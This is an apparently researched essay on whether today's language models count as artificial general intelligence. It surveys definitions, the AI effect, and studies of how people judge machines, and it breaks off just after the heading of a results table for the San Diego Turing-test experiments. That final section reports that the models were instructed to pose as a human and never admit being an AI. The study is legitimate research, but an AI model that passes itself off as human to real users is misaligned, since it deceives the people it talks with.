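# Do today's language models count as artificial general intelligence? The Turing test, the capacity to work, and other criteria

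## What is being asked, and the main kinds of criterion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. People disagree about whether any such machine exists, and the disagreement sharpened once chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, neural networks trained to predict text) came into wide use. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the best of these models already were AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics and attempt a wide range of tasks. The same year, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) placed the same generation of models at the lowest of five levels. Both groups were looking at much the same behaviour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that people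 in another 2023 dispute, over a claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4, also largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed on whether it counted.

Whether today's language models count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the criterion used to decide. People use several criteria, which were developed for different purposes.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast to control. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They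 did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread only after Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, needed a title for a book around 2001 or 2002. He thought his working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the term but liked the alternatives less, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper some years later. He wanted to distinguish his field from narrow AI, such as a program that plays only backgammon. His definition, reproduced in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve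 problems unknown when the system was built. Gubrud's had required usefulness in almost any job. A machine could meet one definition without meeting the other, so the term had two meanings almost from the start.

### What a present-day system consists of

The systems under discussion consist of a language model and the software around it, called a harness. To make the model, engineers first train a neural network to predict text from a very large collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions, reason through a problem before answering, and use tools. The harness gives the finished model tools such as a web browser, keeps notes for it, and runs it for many turns in a row.

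A claim that some model "is AGI" can therefore refer to the bare model or to the model inside a particular harness, and the choice can greatly change a test score. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a benchmark should have tools too. They point out that drivers now have electronic assistance, so comparing a self-driving car with an unassisted driver would be of little use to a buyer.

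### Four criteria and an unstated fifth

The oldest criterion is imitation. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge talks by text with a person and a machine, both unseen, and must decide which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell.

A second kind of criterion is the capacity to work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must act largely without supervision and do better than people, not just as well, across most of the economy. It is unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues suspect it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

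Others count abilities, whether or not anyone would pay for them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with a ten-part score. This kind of breadth differs from what psychologists call general intelligence, which is the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same tendency in LLMs, treating each model as a test-taker. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, against 40 to 60% in typical human data. Krakauer explains that the figure is inflated because the models ranged from early ones that were bad at everything to later ones that were good at everything. In any case, a machine with only five abilities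 could show the same pattern, so the result doesn't help decide whether LLMs have enough abilities to count as AGI.

The remaining explicit criterion is efficiency in learning. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how little preparation a system needs to become good at something new. On this view, a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve it with enough training data.

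Many people rely on none of these criteria. *agi (disambiguation)* describes a friend who, when asked what AGI was, answered that we will know it when we see it, and compared it to a court case about obscenity. This is a real criterion, since people do form such judgments and act on them, but it is a poor public standard because two observers who disagree have no further fact to appeal to. The essay predicts that some company will announce AGI and everyone will argue about it.

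### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

People who agree on a test can still disagree about whether passing it is necessary for AGI, sufficient, or both. If a condition is necessary, a system that fails it is not AGI, whatever else it can do. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as necessary for a system to be general. If a condition is sufficient, any system that meets it is AGI. The wording in OpenAI's Charter is both necessary and sufficient, because the company offers it as a definition.

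Most test results only make it more or less likely that a system is AGI. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client, because people who have one skill tend to have the other. A model that passes may or may not be able to interview a client, so the same mark is weaker evidence about the model. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives an example where the inference fails outright. Google's search engine has long been better than any human at recalling facts, but nobody has called it AGI.

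The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI, including understanding a film, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues accept that some of these tasks may be necessary for AGI, but doubt that passing all five would be sufficient. The cooking task is hard to defend even as a necessary condition, since a paralysed mathematician would fail it despite being intelligent.

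Their argument against the Turing test is weaker. They reason that the test is clearly insufficient because modern LLMs pass some versions of it. This follows only if those LLMs are not AGI, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig dispute. The argument's other reason, that people are easy to fool, is stronger because it does not depend on that assumption.

### Which human, and "can" in what sense

Nearly every wording compares the machine with "humans", which Fletcher and Khan note might mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everybody, or humanity as a whole. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate English speakers count when the task is writing English. No living person reaches the median of trained practitioners in law, accounting, programming and radiology at once, so a machine that did would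 already have a broader range of skills than any individual. Someone who compares the machine with a typical adult and someone who compares it with this composite of practitioners can reach opposite conclusions from the same results without either making a mistake.

The other recurring ambiguity is between capability and deployment. "Outperforms humans at most work" may mean that a system could do the work if employers used it, or that it already does. Morris and colleagues argue for capability, because law, ethics and custom can prevent a capable system from being used. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists two definitions that instead rest on economic results alone, one requiring 100 billion dollars in profits and the other world economic growth of 10%. For its own purposes, METR prefers to define AGI as a system that automates the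 vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

Capability is the better reading if the question concerns intelligence, since regulatory approval does not make a machine more intelligent. It is also harder to check because, as Aguilera Briones points out, feasibility is difficult to establish without deployment. He also notes that firms may replace workers with a machine that is merely cheaper, so deployment figures can overstate capability as well as understate it.

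### Degrees instead of yes or no

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid treating AGI as all-or-nothing by classifying systems on a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which is either narrow (a clearly scoped set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The bottom row, Level 0, holds ordinary software such as calculators.

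| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
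| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on a few. The chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues also place rival definitions of AGI on the grid. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Level 1, many older ones near Level 2, and OpenAI's labour threshold at Level 4. Two people who argue over the word "AGI" may therefore agree on a system's level.

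Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because a developer can build a very capable system and still choose to limit how independently it acts.

The grid gives the parties a shared vocabulary, but applying it requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues do not supply. They also do not fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%, since people have gaps too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that generality is still a matter of yes or no in this scheme. They propose five degrees of it instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid with a taxonomy of human cognition, finds that existing benchmarks still miss parts of the taxonomy and lack robust comparisons with people.

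### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones instead grades the definitions. He sorts them into five families by what they count as an achievement, picks an example of each, and asks how well it would serve independent judges who had to rule on a public claim. A low mark means the definition is hard to apply, whether or not it captures intelligence.

| Family | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
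|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (the Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Match with human ability tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in learning skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He then applies them to a claim he wrote himself: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can be established only under the definition in the top row, and only if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It can't be judged under the economic definition without evidence about jobs, and it isn't established under the other three. In his view, the comparison with an educated adult comes from the ability tests, which require a machine to match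 the person across the whole profile, but the claim rests only on tasks where machines do well.

Someone who thinks today's models count as AGI can reply that the stricter criteria set the wrong standard, and that a system able to do most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not be disqualified for failing odd puzzles or having a weak memory. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force. He treats it as an argument about which definition to adopt, which should be made openly.

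The marks deserve some caution because one person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did the scoring, and he says nobody has yet repeated the exercise. His verdicts also concern systems described in sources from 2024 and 2025. Newer models could overturn a "no" under the same definitions, but the top row would remain vague however good the models became.

### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers would rather stop using "AGI" as a target. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from reliability comparable to human intelligence up to beating the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, so a laboratory that names AGI as its goal has said little about what it is trying to build. Aguilera Briones describes a more radical position, that a shared definition isn't even desirable because the choice of which abilities count reflects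 what people value. *agi (disambiguation)* makes the practical objection that benefits and harms arrive unevenly, and that waiting for a single threshold distracts from them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", and Krakauer suggests speaking of the "dimension of intelligence", which allows for different minds being good at different things.

However, the term "AGI" already has practical uses outside research. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Elon Musk claims in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Policy analysts also use the term, as in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps,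 Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND, an American research organisation.

Forecasters also need a threshold of this kind, and their estimates depend heavily on how it is worded. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. That difference is a good reason to define one's terms, whichever word one keeps.

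The case for dropping "AGI" seems strongest in research, where a scientist can name the specific ability under study without losing anything. It is weaker for contracts and lawsuits, where the parties can't drop a term just because they no longer like it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has adopted new company principles that put less emphasis on AGI than its 2018 Charter, though OpenAI's *our principles* still refers to working with "other AGI efforts".

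## Whether familiarity makes machine intelligence harder to see

Someone who expects to know AGI on sight is relying on an impression, and an impression of a machine can change while the machine stays the same. A chatbot that astonishes people one year may feel like ordinary software the next. Some people therefore argue that familiarity hides machine intelligence. Their argument has three steps:

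1. People mostly judge whether a machine is intelligent by the impression it makes on them, and seldom by a criterion they could write down.
2. That impression fades once the machine becomes ordinary, or once people learn how it works, even if its abilities do not change.
3. Many people would therefore feel that today's models "are not it" whether or not the models were intelligent, so the feeling is weak evidence that they are not.

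The conclusion removes one reason for denying that today's language models are AGI, but it doesn't show that they are. It also doesn't affect anyone who denies it because of particular things the models fail to do. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, over whether the impression of intelligence fades and whether people are wrong to let it.

### Turing's 1948 report

Alan Turing set out the first two steps in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, two years before he published the Turing test. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether we regard a thing's behaviour as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree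 about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has worked out its rules.

Turing then described a small experiment in which a judge plays chess against two opponents, a person and a "paper machine", meaning someone who works out each move with pencil and paper by following written rules. Turing had tried a version of this himself and reported that the judge may find it quite hard to tell the opponents apart. The judge never sees the rules, so knowing them can't make the paper machine seem less intelligent.

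Scholars disagree about what Turing meant by "emotional". Peter Millican takes him to be warning against prejudice. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks he was making a point about the concept of intelligence itself. On her reading, intelligence resembles colour as some philosophers understand it, in that part of what makes a thing red is that it looks red to normal people in normal light. She takes Turing's criterion to be that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the topic. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that nobody could build, such as a gigantic table with a stored reply for every possible conversation.

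If Millican is right, a jaded observer may be missing a fact about the machine. We can't dismiss boredom as a mistake about a hidden fact if Proudfoot is right, because on her reading the observer's response is part of what it means to be intelligent. But she does not count every response, just as we don't call a red tomato brown because it looks brown under green light. Her interrogator is an average person who has no expertise in machines and doesn't know which player is the computer. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for two years, and knows that it is a chatbot, is not in that position. His feeling that "this is not it" carries little weight on either reading.

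### The AI effect

In a radio discussion in 1952, Turing described how people react when a machine acquires a human ability. They look at how the machine does it, find the method "really rather base", and say they wouldn't call it thinking. This reaction is now called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote of a "chorus of critics" who said "That's not thinking" every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016).

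The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and people usually misquote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler, in *CV*, a page about his career, corrects this to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and dates the remark to about 1970. The misquotation is about research topics. Once a program works, people in banking or medicine adopt it, and those who still call themselves AI researchers keep the unsolved problems. That can happen without anyone being biased. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

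The usual example is chess, which people long treated as a proxy for thinking, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Critics replied that the machine had won by brute force. According to Scientific American, chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that after each such success we redefine "real" intelligence so that we still have it and machines don't.

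Hofstadter's own guess about chess suggests a less cynical explanation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong, because it beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing except play chess. Anyone who had shared his guess then had good reason to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence.

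### When a lower opinion of a test is justified

The main rival to the familiarity argument is that people changed their minds because they learned something. Before computers, everyone who played chess at grandmaster level was a human who could also hold a conversation and find the way home, so chess skill looked like a good sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play at that level without general intelligence.

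A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio far above 1 strongly supports the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. The figures below are illustrative, including the 10% starting probability that a machine is generally intelligent.

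| | Before a narrow program wins | After a narrow program wins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of grandmaster chess, given general intelligence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of grandmaster chess without general intelligence | 0.05 | about 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | about 1 |
| A 10% chance of general intelligence rises to | 67% | 10% (no change) |

The last row comes from converting the 10% to odds of 1 to 9, multiplying by the ratio, and converting back to a percentage. A ratio of 18 gives odds of 18 to 9, or 67%. An observer who moves from the first column to the second is still looking for general intelligence but has changed his mind about how well chess detects it.

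The same thing happened with IQ tests. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a student project, a program of about 960 lines, that beat the human average on some of them. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a series, and used a list of 25,143 words for the verbal ones. It could do nothing else, so people could conclude without any prejudice against machines that an IQ score means less when a program earns it.

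In both cases the revision was justified because a machine existed that could do the task and plainly lacked the other abilities. But the revision also applies to failure. Under the new figures, a machine has a 0.1 probability of failing at grandmaster chess whether or not it is generally intelligent, so failure tells us nothing about its general intelligence either. Someone who dismisses chess when a machine wins, and then cites a language model's bad chess as proof that it isn't intelligent, is inconsistent, because they are using the new figures for the win and the old ones for the loss.

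People show bias when they lower their opinion of a test only because a machine has passed it. If the only system to pass is a language model whose general intelligence is in dispute, its success can't show that the test is too easy. Morris and colleagues' argument against the Turing test has the same weakness.

Another mistake is to dismiss abilities one at a time. If ten narrow programs can each do a different task, none of those tasks requires general intelligence on its own, but a single system might still need it to do all ten. The program that plays chess can't translate, for example, so a sceptic who gives each task a ratio of 1 can't conclude that the whole set has a ratio of 1.

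The sceptic has a good answer to this in the case of LLMs. Their training covers an enormous range of tasks, so a model might have picked up hundreds of separate skills and still be poor at learning a new one. Ten likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, but multiplying them assumes that the ten successes are independent given either hypothesis, and successes that all come from the same training data may not be. Breadth is therefore strong evidence that an LLM is not a narrow program like Deep Blue, but weaker evidence that it is more than a large collection of narrow skills. Testing it on tasks unlike anything in its training would help to decide between such a collection and general intelligence.

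Some critics never revised their view. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, starts from the remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a computing machine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The essay stresses that this covers *everything* we know how to order, which would explain why computers keep performing feats that look like thought. For someone who holds this view, winning at chess was no evidence of intelligence (a ratio of 1) long before Deep Blue. He hasn't changed his standard, but no performance could change his mind, so his case rests entirely on the premise that machines only carry out our orders. That premise is harder to defend for machines that learn. Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated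 something. Engineers choose an LLM's data and training method, but they do not write its answers.

### Showing a current model to an earlier researcher

One way to try to remove the effect of familiarity is to imagine showing one of today's models to an AI researcher from ten years ago, who has never used a chatbot that works well or heard anyone call one "autocomplete". If that researcher would have called it intelligent and we do not, perhaps only our familiarity has changed. A writer in Scientific American reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have considered current AI humanlike, maybe even superhuman. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that if one of the newest systems were taken back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, everyone, including researchers in the field, would have said it was intelligent.

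The prediction is plausible, but people have learned how these models fail as well as becoming familiar with them. A researcher in 2016 who read a model's competent legal advice would probably have assumed, as we would about a human lawyer, that the writer could also follow a client's affairs for a year. Users today have learned from experience to check. The earlier researcher would have been more impressed partly because he was still using the old figure, which gave chess a ratio of 18.

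Nobody can test how people in the past would have judged today's models, so anyone who makes the comparison has to guess. The conclusion of *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, depends on such a guess. Its author says that in 2018 he would "probably" have expected AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He finds that the newest models meet the first three conditions. When they fail the fourth, for example because they can't make a sandwich, he mostly blames the harness, the system that connects a model to its tools. Commenters objected that he gave no examples and that the models are much less competent outside programming. One argued that the word "general" in AGI rules out exceptions, since a system that matches people at only some tasks is already called narrow AI.

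The author may remember 2018 correctly, but he wrote the list eight years later, after seeing the models. Gubrud's and Goertzel's early definitions are better evidence because both men wrote them long before these models existed, and both definitions require more than a meaningful attempt at most tasks. A visitor from 1995 might well have been astonished by a current model and still concluded, after checking it against either definition, that it was not artificial general intelligence.

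These two writers' experience also fits poorly with the familiarity argument, because both used the models heavily and became more impressed as the systems improved. *AGI is Here* is by someone who works with the models every day. The writer at Conffab had used most of the major ones for years and regarded them as power tools until December 2025, when new models and harnesses changed his mind.

A more informative version of the thought experiment would give the earlier researcher a month alone with the model. If his opinion of the model fell as he found tasks it couldn't do, he would be learning about its limits. Familiarity would be the better explanation if his opinion fell just as far without his finding any such tasks.

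### Experiments on how people judge AI

Psychologists have tested parts of the argument. Santoro and Monin, then both at Stanford, studied whether people change their idea of what is essentially human when they hear about progress in AI. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, reports that they listed ten human traits that AI seemed to share, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others then read an article, either on the "artificial intelligence revolution" or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human.

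People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than people who had read the article about trees did. Santoro and Monin found the same result in further experiments, including one that only mentioned advances in AI. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the traits humans share with machines, but people considered logic as essential to being human as before. The AI effect, as McCorduck and Tesler describe it, consists of downgrading whatever machines can do. Santoro and Monin gave their finding the same name, but they found a milder effect, in which people give more weight to what machines seem to lack. They also asked about being human, and someone can consider love essential to humanity without thinking it has anything to do with intelligence. They collected their data before ChatGPT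 made language models familiar, so they couldn't test the effect of long use, and they wonder whether regular users will get used to the technology and stop reacting this way.

Contact with AI can lead people to set humans further apart, but it can also lower their view of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when a machine shows social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a humanlike mind, and their view of actual people then falls towards their lower view of the machine. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities incompatible with being human, and people contrasted the two instead.

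Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested whether people respond differently to the same work when they believe a machine produced it. They attributed slogans for a public health campaign at random to either an AI system or a human professional. The preregistered study used nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants found evaluating the slogans less meaningful when they believed that AI had written them. Since the slogans were the same, the label must have caused the difference. However, this is only indirect evidence about judgements of intelligence, because a task can feel less meaningful without the slogans seeming any less clever.

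*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines a trait closer to intelligence but has a weaker design. The researchers gave 129 students in China two short texts on the same subject, one by Baidu's chatbot and one by a student, without saying which was which. The students rated the logic of each from 1 to 5. One group heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument first.

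| | AI's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| With the lecture | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Without the lecture | 3.56 | 4.20 |

Both groups rated the student's text higher than the AI's, but the texts differed, so the AI's may have deserved its lower score. The authorship was hidden, but at least 90% of the students guessed which text was the AI's. The researchers judged that the AI's text had a clear structure but contained invented evidence, while the student's was vivid but poorly argued. In explaining their ratings, those who preferred the student's text tended to overlook its weak logic, and those who preferred the AI's took the invented studies for real ones. Students who had heard the lecture gave the AI's text almost the same score as those who hadn't, but they rated the human text lower. The two groups came from different courses, so the lecture may not be the reason.

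In a second study with 233 volunteers, Cun and colleagues found that people's opinions about the logic of AI writing in general predicted how they rated the two texts, and concluded that preconceptions shape the ratings. But the direction of the link is unclear from their figures. As labelled, the averages show that people who preferred the AI's text had the lowest opinion of AI's logic, at 3.46 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.76 for those who preferred the student's.

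Neither experiment measured familiarity. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming came closer with a survey of 300 people in the United States, published in 2024. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT, reported how often they used such tools, and said whether it could have various mental states. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% thought it might have some degree of conscious experience. The abstract, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2024), says the answers varied with how often people used the tools. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper in Canada, that the researchers had expected frequent users to attribute less consciousness to the chatbot because they would come to see it as a tool, but frequent users attributed more.

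This is the opposite of what the familiarity argument predicts. Cun and colleagues similarly found that frequent users had a somewhat better opinion of AI's logic than occasional users, 3.69 against 3.49. Neither result refutes the argument. People who are already inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may use it more, and using a model is different from knowing how it works, which was Turing's main concern. Consciousness also differs from intelligence. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) treat experience, such as having emotions, separately from abilities like reasoning and planning. Still, the claim that daily use dulls our sense of machine intelligence now needs evidence, preferably from a study that follows the same people over several years.

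None of this shows how many people believe AGI exists. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a larger survey of 1,736 people in Poland, is also about consciousness rather than AGI. Even a good poll on AGI would only count opinions, and Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

### The ELIZA effect

People can also overestimate a machine's intelligence. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by processing what the user typed. Many early users reportedly became convinced that it understood them, even when they heard how it worked. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because it talks is now called the ELIZA effect. Researchers still use ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests.

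In 1948, Turing wrote that playing against a paper machine gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive", though he knew the machine was only a set of rules.

The ELIZA effect especially weakens the thought experiment about the earlier researcher. Someone who meets a fluent machine for the first time is not yet used to it, but is also the person most likely to overrate it. Even before ELIZA, Weizenbaum had considered this problem in connection with a program that played a board game. He proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they took to catch on. The impression of intelligence could fade because people have seen through a trick, as on his account, or because they have grown used to something real, as on the familiarity argument. The fading looks the same from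 outside in either case, so by itself it supports neither explanation.

Anyone who discounts the bored user's "no" should therefore discount the newcomer's "yes" as well.

### Telling bias from learning

One safeguard is for people to write down which tasks would count, and why, before the next model appears, so that they can't quietly adjust the list to fit its results. They should also write down what would make them drop a task, such as another machine passing it while failing at everything else. Otherwise they would be stuck with bad tests like chess. Hofstadter published his guess about chess 18 years before Deep Blue won, so anyone can see that dropping chess corrected a failed prediction.

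Blind ratings can help show whether judges are biased against AI. A researcher could take texts by people and by a model, label half of each kind correctly and half incorrectly, and ask readers to rate them. If readers give lower ratings to texts labeled as AI, whoever wrote them, they are biased. If they give lower ratings to the model's texts under either label, those texts are probably worse. The experiment by Cun and colleagues also shows that removing names isn't enough when readers can tell from the style who wrote a text, so an editor would first have to rewrite all the texts in one style.

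Turing's 1950 test has a similar safeguard, because the judge questions a hidden person as well as a hidden machine. Proudfoot points out that judges in early contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, were so afraid of embarrassing themselves by mistaking a machine for a person that they became extremely suspicious. In the 2003 contest, each of the two hidden humans was mistaken for a machine by at least one judge. If the judges had questioned only machines, their suspicion would have seemed like good judgement.

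The last safeguard is to apply the same standard to people. Monin told Simmons that each advance in AI brings the complaint that it is "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. McCorduck observes that machines don't yet think like Einstein, but most people don't either, and nobody questions their humanity because of it. A critic who says a model isn't intelligent because it sometimes invents a source or fails at a puzzle should be willing to say the same of a person who does so.

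However, the same standard does not always lead to the same inference. If Sanghi and Dowe's program and a person both score 105 on an IQ test, a fair judge should give them equal credit for the test but can still expect that only the person could plan a holiday.

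## The San Diego Turing test, 2025 to 2026

Turing's 1950 test holds a person and a machine to the same standard by hiding both from the judge. Two cognitive scientists in San Diego have run it with modern language models, and some of the models passed. How much we can learn about AGI from a pass depends on the instructions the models received, the number of games, and the questions the judges chose to ask.

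### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

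Turing's pass mark therefore depends on how often men fool the interrogator, which somebody has to measure. If men succeeded in 40% of games, a machine would have to succeed in about 40% too.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. He thought that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

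Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. The imagined witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it has no talent for poetry, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is too low by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, which may be accidental, but he notes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man must hide how good it is at arithmetic.

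### How the experiments worked

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported two experiments with five-minute conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) republished both in the journal PNAS and added a third with 15-minute conversations. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

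In each game, the interrogator saw a split screen with two text chats, one with a human witness and one with a machine. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. In many earlier studies, the interrogator met only one witness and had to say whether it was a person. That format is easier for a machine because a trusting judge can call every witness human. With two witnesses, an interrogator who picks the machine as the human must also judge the real person to be the machine. Interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time in this two-witness format.

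The first experiment had 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, and the second had 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The two experiments produced 1,023 usable games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. Messages could have at most 300 characters. The software delayed the machines' replies to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type.

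The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts (the written instructions a model receives before the conversation). In the minimal prompt, the researchers told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, doesn't know much about the world, and doesn't try very hard to seem human. It was to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and mostly reply in fewer than five words.

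Both prompts, including the "minimal" one, gave the models recent news, the rules of the game, and advice to keep most messages very short and never admit to being an AI. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts and seven models on a public website. They then tested it on new people, so the choice alone did not inflate the results, but the scores show how the models performed with the best prompt they had found rather than a typical one.

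The study tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the minimal prompt. It also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they couldn't spot ELIZA, a good score for any other machine would mean little.

### Who won

The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups | Online, 15 min |
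|---|---|---|---|---|
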